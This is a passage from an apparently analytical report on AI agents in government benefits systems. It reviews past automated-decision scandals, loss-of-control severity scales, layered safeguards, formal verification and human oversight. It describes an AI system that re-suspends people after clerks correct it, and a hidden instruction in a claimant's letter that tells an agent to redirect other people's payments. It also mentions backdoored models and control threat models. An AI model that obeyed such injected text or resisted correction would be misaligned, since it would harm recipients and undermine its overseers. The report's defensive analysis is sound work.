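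### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the program could spread those wages over every week of the quarter. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden income.

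MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't give a satisfactory answer in time, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud without human review. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

Michigan's unemployment agency falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud using a computer system called MiDAS. In 2015 it stopped letting the system make fraud findings without human involvement. It later reviewed about 22,000 findings that MiDAS had made by itself and found that 93 percent were wrong. The results became public around the end of 2016, about three years after the system began. Michigan refunded roughly $21 million and later agreed to a $20 million settlement, a total of about $1,000 for each person affected. Some of them had gone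 bankrupt in the meantime, so this figure doesn't measure everything they lost.

Robodebt and MiDAS used fixed rules, not AI. In both, a program treated a person's average earnings as evidence of what they earned in a particular week or fortnight. A clerk with the payslips could have seen the mistake immediately, but the agencies had set up the process so that often no clerk checked them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

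The Dutch tax authority paid parents advances to help with childcare costs. From 2013 it used a machine-learning risk model, trained on past cases, to score applications and select some for staff to review. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The reviewers could see that an application had a high score but not why.

Parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid share of the childcare fees. The authority demanded the full amount back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. It also stopped current payments, so some families lost their childcare while having to repay past benefits.

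The model influenced which parents came under scrutiny, but it was officials who interpreted the law to mean that parents could lose their entire benefit over a small fault, and the courts upheld that interpretation for years. Some of the worst-treated families came under suspicion through conventional fraud investigations, without the model. AI was therefore not the only cause of the scandal, although the model could direct a very harsh policy at certain groups more often than others.

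The authority has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. In a prominent early case, it stopped the benefits of several hundred families in 2014. The national ombudsman criticised their treatment in 2017, the government acknowledged serious wrongdoing in 2019, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Recognised victims receive at least 30,000 euros each, so the minimum payments exceed 1.2 billion euros in total. Official estimates of the full cost of redress are several times higher.

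### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Phoenix, the payroll system for Canadian federal employees, is a useful comparison for benefits services because both have to turn personal records into regular payments. It ran on commercial software with many custom additions and used no AI to decide what people should receive.

The government introduced Phoenix in February 2016, after cancelling a planned pilot and cutting about 1,200 pay adviser jobs. In April it moved the remaining departments to the new system and shut down the old one. Some employees received too much, others too little, and some nothing. By July 2018, Phoenix had caused problems for close to 80 percent of 290,000 public servants.

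In July 2016, five months after the launch, officials acknowledged that errors and delays had affected about 82,000 people. They expected to fix the problems by the end of October for another C$20 million. By June 2025 the system had cost more than C$5.1 billion, though that total covers more than repairs. In February 2026, ten years after the launch, 216,000 transactions were still in the backlog.

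Phoenix is hard to classify under the definition of loss of control. Officials knew about the errors, wanted to correct them and had the authority to, but couldn't do so promptly. They also couldn't switch Phoenix off without stopping everybody's pay, because the old system was gone. By September 2017 the responsible department had analysed only 6 of the 200 custom programs that might be producing errors.

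Phoenix therefore meets the definition, although nobody was resisting the officials. An unpaid employee has the same problem whether the software resists correction or is just too tangled to fix easily, and a government needs a way to pay her in either case. That is a reason to keep the definition broad, although one could object that many failed computer projects would also meet it. The cause matters once repairs begin. Phoenix didn't work against the clerks who corrected its mistakes, while the AI system in the earlier example suspended people again overnight.

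### What the older cases can show about AI

| Case | Use of AI | People affected | Time until officials admitted the fault | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None | About 433,000 | More than 4 years | About A$1.4 billion in refunds and settlements |
| Michigan | None | About 40,000 | About 3 years | About $41 million in refunds and settlement |
| Netherlands | A learned risk score helped select cases | More than 40,000 parents | About 5 years | More than €1.2 billion in minimum payments alone |
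| Phoenix | None | About 230,000 by 2018 | 5 months | More than C$5.1 billion for the whole system |

The periods run from the start of each system, except in the Netherlands, where the count starts with the 2014 case.

These cases are evidence of how governments behave after a computer has made a large number of bad decisions, but not of how often a modern AI agent would make mistakes or whether it would resist correction. In the Robodebt, MiDAS and Dutch tax authority cases, governments accused people of owing money. Officials could dismiss complaints as excuses, and the errors appeared to save public funds. Phoenix left government employees without pay, and those employees had unions. These differences may explain why officials admitted Phoenix's faults much sooner.

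The four notorious cases in the table are a poor basis for estimating how long a typical error lasts, because mistakes that an agency catches within a week don't become scandals and undiscovered errors can't be included.

AI could make the repairs either easier or harder. Once the Australian government accepted that income averaging was unlawful, it could look for every debt based on averaging and withdraw them all. If an AI agent judged each case separately, there might be no single formula to reject. Staff at the invented agency, working at their normal rate, would need a full year to redo a year's 5.28 million record changes. Another AI system could recheck the files much faster, but it could miss errors if it shared the first system's faults.

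### How severe and persistent a benefits failure could be

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research compare AI failures by their severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a failure affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. From these they derive three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but still possible, to contain.
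- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that could count as loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Of those 12, eight were bounded losses of control and four were strict. They set the line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. They based this figure on a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and adjusted it for inflation.

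By this measure, the silent error that costs recipients $48 million a year would remain a deviation for 29 years. The selective refusal withholds $150 million a month and would not cross the threshold until the tenth month, by which time the 100,000 people affected would have gone nine months without an income. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, so their definition is narrower than the one used here.

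It is harder to say whether the missed batch qualifies. It is worth $3.75 billion, well above the $1.4 billion line, but the recipients would still get the money late. The delay would reach the line only if it caused them other losses averaging $560 each. If thieves took the money and nobody could recover it, the same batch would clearly qualify.

Phoenix exceeded the financial threshold without any AI, costing the equivalent of more than US$3 billion. Robodebt falls below the threshold if one counts only refunds and settlements, and probably above it if one includes the cancelled debts. Neither should be counted as an AI failure, but they suggest that ordinary administrative work can cause damage of this size.

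The economic cost of a failure in a benefits system is a reasonable guide to its severity but a poor guide to how hard it is to stop. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, though they acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent, so a low-cost failure counts as easy to interrupt. Selective refusal could cost little by national standards and still be very hard to end. Robodebt was expensive, but ministers could have stopped it with a single decision.

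Stix and colleagues also describe loss of control as a potentially "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when it happened. A benefits agency might let experienced clerks leave as an AI system took over their work, and later shut down the old software. Each step could look sensible, and payments could remain accurate throughout. Officials might not discover that they had no other way to pay people until they needed one.

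A benefits failure by itself would not become a strict loss of control. If the invented agency stopped all payments for a year and never made them up, people would lose $180 billion. Stix and colleagues put the top of their scale at about $550 trillion, more than 3,000 times as much. Many people could become homeless or ill, and some could die. But farms, shops, banks and the rest of the government would still exist, and officials could use them to get money or food to people while they built another payment system.

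Restoring payments would be harder if the same AI system also controlled the banks, electricity and communications that recovery depends on, but even then the loss of control might not be permanent. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. Stix and colleagues classify this as a bounded loss of control because people eventually take the systems offline and begin a slow recovery.

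## Keeping AI separate from decisions and money

An AI agent that can't write to records or release payments has few ways to do serious damage by itself, whatever causes it to fail. An agency can use AI for the laborious task of reading the evidence in a case and working out what should change, and leave the remaining steps to simpler programs and people the agent cannot reach.

### A protected design for the invented agency

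Suppose a recipient writes to the invented agency about her new bank account and confirms the request with a PIN. Her request goes through five stages.

1. The AI agent reads her letter and a copy of her record. The copy dates from the night before and sits on a separate computer, so nothing the agent does to it affects the real record. The agent fills in a short form with her record number, the old and new account numbers, and the reference number of the letter.
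2. A fixed rule program tests the form. It checks that she entered a valid PIN, that the PIN belongs to this record, that the new number has the right format, and that the day's changes are still below a cap.
3. A write service, the only program that can change bank accounts, makes the change. It first confirms that the real record still shows the old number on the form, because she may have spoken to a clerk that morning. It keeps the old number and sends a notice to the address already on file.
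4. A separate authority, like the Treasury in the United States, releases the weekly batch. It can refuse a payment file but cannot edit one.
5. A team outside the payment department carries out reconciliation, an independent comparison of the payments sent with the payments that the records justify. It also traces a sample of changed accounts back to the original letters.

Suppose her letter contains a hidden instruction for the agent to redirect ten other people's payments too. If the agent follows the instruction, it fills in eleven forms. The rule program finds a PIN for one of them and rejects the other ten. It looks up the PIN in the identity system's records rather than relying on the agent to report it, and it never reads the letter.

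If the agent misreads a digit of the new account number, the error is harder to catch because the form may still pass every rule. The agency could check who owns the account, as the US Treasury now does, or ask the recipient to type the number herself.

The design is weakest against a criminal who has the victim's details and PIN, because every stage can work as intended and still send the money to the criminal. Reconciliation doesn't catch the fraud, since the payment matches the record and the record matches the request. The victim's best chance of finding out in time is the notice sent to her existing address.

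Reconciliation would miss much more if it only compared payments with records, because a false record produces a matching payment. Suppose an agent made 440 of a month's 44,000 account changes without any request. If staff checked a random sample of 300 changes against the letters requesting them, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one change with no letter.

### What the technical barriers stop

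The five stages depend on barriers that security specialists have long used for people and ordinary programs. On May 1, 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States applied these barriers to AI agents in guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published.

Under least privilege, the hypothetical agency's AI agent can open only the record it is working on, so a hijacked agent can't search all 10 million records. Permissions tend to grow once a system is in use, so the six agencies want operators to set privileges for each subtask and revoke them as soon as it ends. They would also prohibit AI agents from changing their own privileges.

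Separation of duties divides an action among several parties so that none can complete it alone. The agencies suggest assigning planning, reading and acting to different agents. At the invented agency, someone who took over the AI agent would still have to get past the rule program and the release authority. But an administrator with the passwords to all five systems could carry out every step alone. The separation also fails if one part relies on another's output without checking it, for example if the rule program doesn't verify the agent's report that a caller has passed the identity check.

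Each agent also needs its own identity, which in practice is a cryptographic key, a secret number the agent uses to sign its requests. A register lists every key and what its owner may do, and other systems reject requests signed with any key that isn't listed. If 50 agents shared one account, investigators could not tell which of them had changed a record. But a key does not show whether an agent is following the agency's instructions or a criminal's, and anyone who steals the key can pose as the agent.

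A key also can't show which AI model the agent is using, since most agencies would use a model on a supplier's computers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a possible solution, in which the supplier commits to a particular model and then provides a cryptographic proof that this model produced each response. The agency could then detect if an intermediary had substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had changed the text in transit. A model with a backdoor would still pass, because the proof doesn't show that the model's answers are right.

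Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker gains by stealing one. A digital pass that covers one record and expires after ten minutes is far less useful to a thief than a password that opens every record for 90 days. The protection is weaker against an attacker who controls the AI agent, because the agency issues the agent a new pass with every task.

The agencies also recommend that a central service check the agent's permission for every action. The invented agency makes 20,000 record changes a day, or about one every 1.4 seconds in an eight-hour day, which a computer can easily handle. But every change then depends on the central service. If it breaks down, all changes stop under a cautious design or go through unchecked under a careless one. The check also establishes only that the agent is allowed to make a change, so a permitted change may still be a mistake.

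Isolated networks keep an intruder who takes over the agent from reaching the payment system. The agent's computer has no internet connection and can send only forms to the rule program. One wrong setting can undo this isolation, as happened when Claude reached real organisations although its instructions said it was in a closed simulation.

Finally, the software around the agent keeps the logs, and the agent cannot write to them. A person must approve any request to delete an entry. If an agent concealed a mistake in a claimant's file, the logs would still record the concealment. However, investigators can use only the logs that an agency keeps. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity failures leave US Social Security data at risk* reports that by July 2025 SSA had still not met federal logging rules that GAO had found it breaching in 2023. The rules require an agency to be able to search its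 logs within 72 hours of a cyber incident. By December 2023, 20 federal agencies had missed the deadline for meeting these rules.

### A cap on changes

The cap in the rule program limits the damage if the other barriers fail. The invented agency allows 3,000 bank account changes a day, 50% more than it normally makes. An attacker who controlled every change for three days before anyone noticed could redirect 9,000 payments, worth $13.5 million. Without a cap, a program could change every account in a single run and expose all $15 billion that the agency pays each month.

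| Time before anyone notices | Payments exposed with the cap | Monthly amount exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3,000 | 4.5 million dollars |
| 3 days | 9,000 | 13.5 million dollars |
| 22 working days | 66,000 | 99 million dollars |
| Any period, with no cap | 10 million | 15 billion dollars |

The agency might lose less than this, because a changed account receives nothing until its weekly batch goes out. If the 9,000 changes were spread evenly across the four groups, the next batch would include 2,250 of them, worth about $3.4 million, and staff could restore the rest before their payments went out. But an attacker who knew the payment calendar would choose only people in the next batch.

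Slower thefts can stay below the cap. On a normal day honest recipients use 2,000 of the 3,000 allowed changes, so a thief could add 1,000 more without exceeding the cap and redirect 4.5 million dollars in three days. The criminals in the earlier example, who made 20 false changes a day, would stay well below it. Lowering the cap to 2,200 would allow fewer false changes but would also block honest requests on busy days.

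The cap also counts only bank accounts, so it wouldn't stop an agent from raising one benefit from 1,500 dollars to 1.5 million or marking thousands of living people as dead. The agency needs separate limits on the size of a payment and on the number of payments it suspends in a day. Limiting the number of changes doesn't work for the payment program's code, because a single change there affects everyone. Before installing new code, the agency could run it on a copy of last month's records and compare the results with what it actually paid. If the law hasn't changed and the new code would pay 40,000 people 100 dollars less, the code is wrong.

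A cap can also delay legitimate changes. An attacker could use up the day's allowance by sending thousands of junk requests early in the morning. If a bank closed and 100,000 recipients had to move their accounts, moving them all would take 100 working days with room for only 1,000 spare changes a day. Somebody therefore needs the authority to raise the cap, but a corrupt official with that authority could raise it to commit a theft.

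### Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks

Besides recommending barriers, the six agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They leave each organisation to classify an agent's actions by likely effect and by how easily staff could reverse them.

Some work in a benefits agency probably meets this test. An agent could answer general questions about the rules without opening anyone's record, although wrong answers can still cost callers money. It could also test new software on invented claimants, if the test system is separate from the live one. Booking appointments is a borderline case, since the reason for an appointment may be private.

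Changing bank accounts fails both criteria. Medical files are sensitive, and an agent that gathers evidence for a disability claim may influence whether someone has an income. If read strictly, the advice therefore excludes most of the work a benefits agency would want an agent to do.

The protected design doesn't avoid this. It makes the agent's own action less risky, because filling in a form changes nothing until other programs act on it. But the agent still reads a real person's record, and preventing it from changing the record doesn't prevent leaks.

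Some evidence supports a looser reading of the guidance. It recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents only ever did low-risk work. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, summarised the guidance as advising against broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems", which seems to leave room for narrow access. The six agencies may have meant the strict rule as the safe course for now and the barriers as protection for organisations that go further. Until security practices and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

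The guidance is also mainly about agents. It largely doesn't cover a language model that sorts medical records for a clerk and takes no action of its own, even though the records are just as sensitive.

### The same AI on both sides of a check

The five stages protect the invented agency only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the agency has one coding agent write the rule program, the write service and the tests for both. The coding agent misreads the daily cap of 3,000 changes in total as 3,000 for each AI agent. With ten AI agents running, the system allows 30,000 changes a day, and every test passes because the tests contain the same mistake.

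Hiring a second company to check the code may not help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that an established engineering standard defines independent checking by technical, managerial and financial separation. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still share blind spots because they license the same AI model. The paper also cites two studies from 2026 in which coding agents worked separately, but their programs still showed substantial common-mode failure, meaning they failed together.

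The same difficulty arises if the agency uses a second AI agent to check the first agent's forms. The six agencies recommend a similar arrangement, in which several AI agents approve moderately important actions and a person also approves the most important ones. The extra agents help less if they often make the same mistakes.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured this by having pairs of models judge the same claims, using 15 models from five families. In one comparison, both models accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always go wrong together. Reading the models' internal signals instead of their answers reduced the false agreement to 9.1 percent because the judgments were more accurate, but the errors were no more independent.

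When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.25 can make shared errors much more common. Suppose the agent and the checker each judge 1 percent of the invented agency's 20,000 daily record changes wrongly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2 changes a day (20,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). With a correlation of 0.25, both would be wrong on about 50, because the chance of a shared error rises from 0.01² to 0.01² + 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.99. The correlation in benefits work could be lower or higher than in the study. It might well be higher when one model reviews another's work, since a persuasive explanation could mislead the reviewer.

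Using a different model for the check helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that pairs of AI reviewers found. Reviews by the same model shared 52.2 percent of their findings, compared with 37 to 46 percent for reviews by different models. A different model therefore added more new findings, although the paper presents this as a description, not a test of whether errors are correlated.

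Buying AI models from several suppliers doesn't guarantee much variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different suppliers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, so the number of suppliers may overstate how different their models are. An agency would do better to rely on other kinds of checks, such as fixed rules and notices to recipients. These aren't prone to the same misreadings as a language model, unless a language model wrote the rules.

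### Proving that the barriers work

If AI writes the code for the barriers, someone has to make sure the code is correct. Reviewers can overlook mistakes, and tests cover only the examples someone thought to try. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must do, for every input the specification covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step and rejects invalid proofs, so an AI model can write the proof without anyone having to trust the model. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

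Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The operating system core seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, while its proofs and supporting material come to about 200,000 lines, according to Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). AI has changed this quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into their own programs.

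The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to turn 239 of these tests into proofs that no input smaller than 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed.

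A proof that a file-reading library has no memory errors would be useful to a benefits agency, which has to open files from strangers every day. An attacker can sometimes use such an error to take over the computer that opens the file. The proof rules out this attack, at least for the parts of the library it covers.

The proofs do not show that a program calculates benefits correctly. Robodebt's program could have passed such a test, because dividing a year's income by 26 doesn't cause a crash. This is a logic bug, a fault in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

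Ruling out a logic bug requires someone to specify the right behaviour, and the proof checker can't verify that they have. For example, if the invented agency specifies that its program must never pay anyone more than the law allows, a program that pays nobody anything meets the specification.

AI models make mistakes of this sort when they write specifications. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models 1,403 short human-written programs and descriptions of what each should do. Of these programs, 903 were wrong. Some of the wrong programs passed verification, either because the model's specification was too weak to expose the bug or because the model copied the bug into the specification. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem.

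*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a similar result for formal descriptions of existing software. Descriptions written by leading AI models scored near 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for matching the real code. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification work, so they have an interest in arguing that experts are needed, but a separate research team produced the result.

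One partial remedy is to have a model write the specification in two very different formal languages and compare the results. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports that the rate at which two wrong versions shared the same mistake fell from 25.2 to 21.9 percent on one set of problems and from 10.1 to 5.7 percent on another.

Specifications are easier to write for the barriers than for benefits law. Officials can read short rules such as "the write service accepts no more than 3,000 changes of bank account in a day" and "every change has a valid PIN behind it", and mathematicians can make them exact. The rule program and the write service are also small and shouldn't need to change often, which makes them the best candidates for formal verification at the invented agency.

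A proof also depends on its assumptions about the computer. The October proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on a simulated RISC-V processor. A write service might handle many requests at once, and two that arrived together could both take the last place under the cap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete program on x86, a far more common type of processor. Neither project deals with COBOL on a mainframe, where many agencies keep their core records.

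A more modest method for the benefit rules themselves is to write the law and the code side by side. A lawyer can then compare each rule with the article of law beside it, which is much harder with old COBOL. *Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language for this purpose and used it for French family benefits. The rules came from 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders, and took about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Comparing the results with those of an existing program showed that the older program had missed an exception for families with one child in overseas territories. *CUTECat* (2024) later tested a much larger Catala program for French housing benefits, with 19,655 lines.

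The agency has to update its proofs when the law changes. Donaldson reports that one new feature in seL4 required about a person-year of further proof work. Engineers at Amazon's cloud computing business had verified the program that decides who is allowed to do what, which is similar to the agency's permission checks. As the code grew, small edits could break the proofs, and this delayed new releases. AI models are getting better at repairing proofs, so the problem may shrink, but someone will still have to read each new specification and decide whether it matches the law.

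### What the barriers cost

The protected design can also inconvenience honest recipients. If it delays each change of bank account by one day, every weekly batch will miss a day's changes, and about 500 people's payments will go to their old accounts. Those whose old account has closed may have to wait for the agency to pay them again.

The same barriers would hurt people with disability claims less. They already wait an average of 184 days at SSA, so an extra day for checking would add about half a percent. Much of the work on their claims is collecting and reading medical evidence, and AI can help with that without being able to change records. If that help shortened the wait by a tenth, or about 18 days, the separate write service and release authority would add back only one day.

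A strict reading of the six agencies' advice would keep agents out of medical files altogether, which would give up the entire 18-day saving. No agency has yet demonstrated a saving of that size, and wrongly refusing someone sooner doesn't help anyone. But waiting also harms people who run out of money, and lists of security incidents don't include that harm. The case for letting AI read these files under tight limits is therefore much stronger than the case for letting it change them.

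The agency also has to pay for the extra work. If the rule program refers 5 percent of record changes to clerks, the clerks will have 1,000 cases a day to review. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 21 people. If each clerk costs the agency 80,000 dollars a year, the total is about 1.7 million dollars a year, far less than the 13.5 million that three bad days would put at risk under the cap. Because SSA has been cutting staff, hiring and training the clerks may be more difficult than funding them.

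Building the design could be the larger expense. The hypothetical agency would have to add a copying system, a rule program and a write service to its old core system, then test them while payments continue. A new government computer system can itself leave people unpaid, as Canada's Phoenix payroll system did. A small agency, such as a state unemployment office, might not have enough specialists to run five separate systems and could give all five to the same contractor.

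The agent also becomes less useful. It can prepare the widow's change of account and her claim for survivor's benefit, but it can't tell her that either is complete. If she called a clerk that morning, the agent may have no record of it, because it reads a copy made the night before.

The full set of checks matters most for changes that reduce or stop a payment and for changes to bank accounts, which make up only 2,000 of the agency's 20,000 daily record changes. A new telephone number could go through sooner, unless a change of bank account follows within a few days. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends introducing agents in phases and giving them more access and independence only as the results justify it. The invented agency could begin by having the agent fill in forms that nobody acts on and comparing them with its clerks' decisions.

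## Human approval, appeals and legal duties

Technical barriers can reject a form with no valid PIN, but they can't determine whether a payslip shows $150 or $1,500. Agencies leave such judgments to the staff who check an AI system's work and the recipients who complain when it goes wrong. Laws on automated decisions also rely heavily on these two groups.

### When a person can step in

A person can approve an AI agent's action before it takes effect, watch the agent at work with the power to stop it, or review its actions afterwards.

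| Form of control | Failures it catches best | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A mistake visible in a single case, such as a misread payslip | Actions the agent should have proposed but didn't, and patterns across many cases |
| Monitoring with power to stop | A sudden surge, such as thousands of suspensions in an hour | Slow or scattered errors, and a single bad change to the payment program |
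| Review afterwards | Patterns, and concealed errors if staff go back to the original evidence | Harm that recipients suffer before the review |

An approver sees only what the agent proposes. If the agent overlooks a widow's right to a survivor's benefit, it never starts the claim, and no clerk receives a request to review. To find that error, someone has to search the records for people who should have received a benefit and didn't.

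Staff who monitor the whole service might notice, without opening any files, that suspensions have risen from 50 an hour to 2,000. They also have to act quickly, because the invented agency makes about 2,500 record changes an hour. If the officer on duty takes half an hour to find a manager who can order a stop, another 1,250 changes go through.

Later review works well for actions that staff can still undo, such as a change of bank account before the recipient's next payment. It works much less well for a stopped disability benefit, because the recipient may miss a rent payment before staff review the decision.

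### The cost of approving everything

Suppose staff at the invented agency have to approve each of the 20,000 daily record changes. At three minutes each, the work takes 1,000 hours a day. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on it gets through 120 changes, so the agency needs about 167 reviewers. At $80,000 a year each, they cost about $13 million a year.

A reviewer can compare an account number with a letter in three minutes, but can't read a thousand-page medical file in that time. If 1,000 of the changes need half an hour each, the total rises to 1,450 hours and the agency needs about 242 reviewers.

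Human reviewers still miss some errors. If 1 percent of the agent's 20,000 daily changes are wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of those errors, 80 get through each day, or 1,760 in a month of 22 working days. Both rates are assumptions, and 1 percent could easily be too low for difficult decisions, which people also get wrong. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44 percent of US food stamp denials are incorrect. The catch rate also matters greatly, since 20 errors would get through each day if reviewers caught 90 percent of them, and 160 if they caught 20 percent.

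Reviewers can also reject correct changes. If they reject 2 percent of the 19,800 correct changes, 396 people a day face a delay, nearly twice the number of errors the agent made.

The agency could save much of this effort by sending reviewers only the changes that could do most harm. Suppose it picks the 2,000 changes of bank account and another 1,000 that reduce or stop a payment. At six minutes each, twice as long as before, the work takes 300 hours and 50 reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on checking AI in public services, says that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on their competence. If the AI agent decides which cases are doubtful, its confident mistakes may never reach a person. A fixed rule based on the type of change avoids this problem, and staff can check a random sample of the other 17,000.

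### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and discount information that contradicts it. Estimates of its strength vary across experiments, partly because the participants and tasks differ.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 percent.

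On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, the control group answered 38 percent correctly. Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, to about 20 percent. On easy questions, it cut accuracy by about two-thirds, although only four questions were easy. The caseworkers also could barely judge how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship.

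One in five is far below the assumed catch rate of 60 percent, but the two figures measure different things, since a caseworker could reject the chatbot's suggestion and still choose another wrong answer. The questions were deliberately difficult, and the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. The caseworkers help people apply for several programs and don't decide claims, so officials who specialise in one benefit might do better.

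The chatbots still helped overall. Caseworkers with the most accurate ones scored 27 points above the control group's average of 49 percent. However, caseworkers ignored many correct suggestions. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau".

Tests with real officials are more reassuring. Magesh and colleagues found little evidence of automation bias among eight adjudicators who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. An AI tool drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, which the adjudicators could edit before submitting. In a randomised trial that produced 788 drafts with and without the tool, adjudicators used the AI's version unchanged 22 percent of the time and discarded it only 1 percent of the time. Quality reviewers, who didn't know where each draft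 came from, clearly preferred the edited versions to the AI's own.

But the adjudicators had no backlog to clear and knew they were part of a trial, which may have made them more careful. They were also improving questions, whereas an approver has to spot wrong decisions, so the trial doesn't show how often an approver would catch one. The tool reduced the average time by only four seconds, which was not statistically significant.

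An older study, *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021), found no evidence of automation bias among 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The childcare benefits scandal may have made them unusually wary of algorithms. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a partial explanation for the conflicting results. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not, but the evidence for it was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the other participants were online workers with no stake in the answers.

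Two further experiments measured how often people follow incorrect or biased AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the US public followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9 percent. The 9 percent is 143 of all 1,592 cases, including those in which the advice was correct, so the share of incorrect advice that people followed may be much higher. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals often rejected the advice, but no more often when the AI was biased. They followed it in 55 percent of cases either way.

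A catch rate of 60 percent is therefore plausible for trained officials with enough time, but probably too high for tired generalists. None of these experiments measured how often officials stop an AI agent's wrong record changes, so an agency would have to measure its own rate by planting known errors.

### How an office can weaken or strengthen approval

Working conditions, as well as attitudes to AI, affect whether people correct its mistakes. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure with Avola, a tool that recommends benefit decisions to caseworkers, who have the final say. Caseworkers may be short of time, and if they depart from the recommendation, they have to write a justification that quality staff then check. In the scenario, a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation because that is easier, and someone loses a benefit she was entitled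 to. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies. Reviewers can form their own judgment before they see the recommendation, and give written reasons whether they agree or disagree. Managers can give reviewers time to think, and can audit a sample of the cases where they agreed with the recommendation. At the invented agency, a clerk could type the income from the payslip before the screen shows the agent's figure. If she enters $150 and the agent has $1,500, the software can flag the difference without relying on her to question the agent's figure.

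Approval records can also reveal rubber-stamping. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests looking for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them, or who never override the system. At the hypothetical agency, an official who approved 1,000 changes in a six-hour day would spend an average of less than 22 seconds on each.

But officials who often override a system may still be overseeing it badly. Rambjer studied Swedish caseworkers who could depart from an algorithm's recommendations on how to support jobseekers. Their departures lowered employment rates and directed less of the help to those who needed it most. Officials may also ignore some of a system's outputs. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and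 found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

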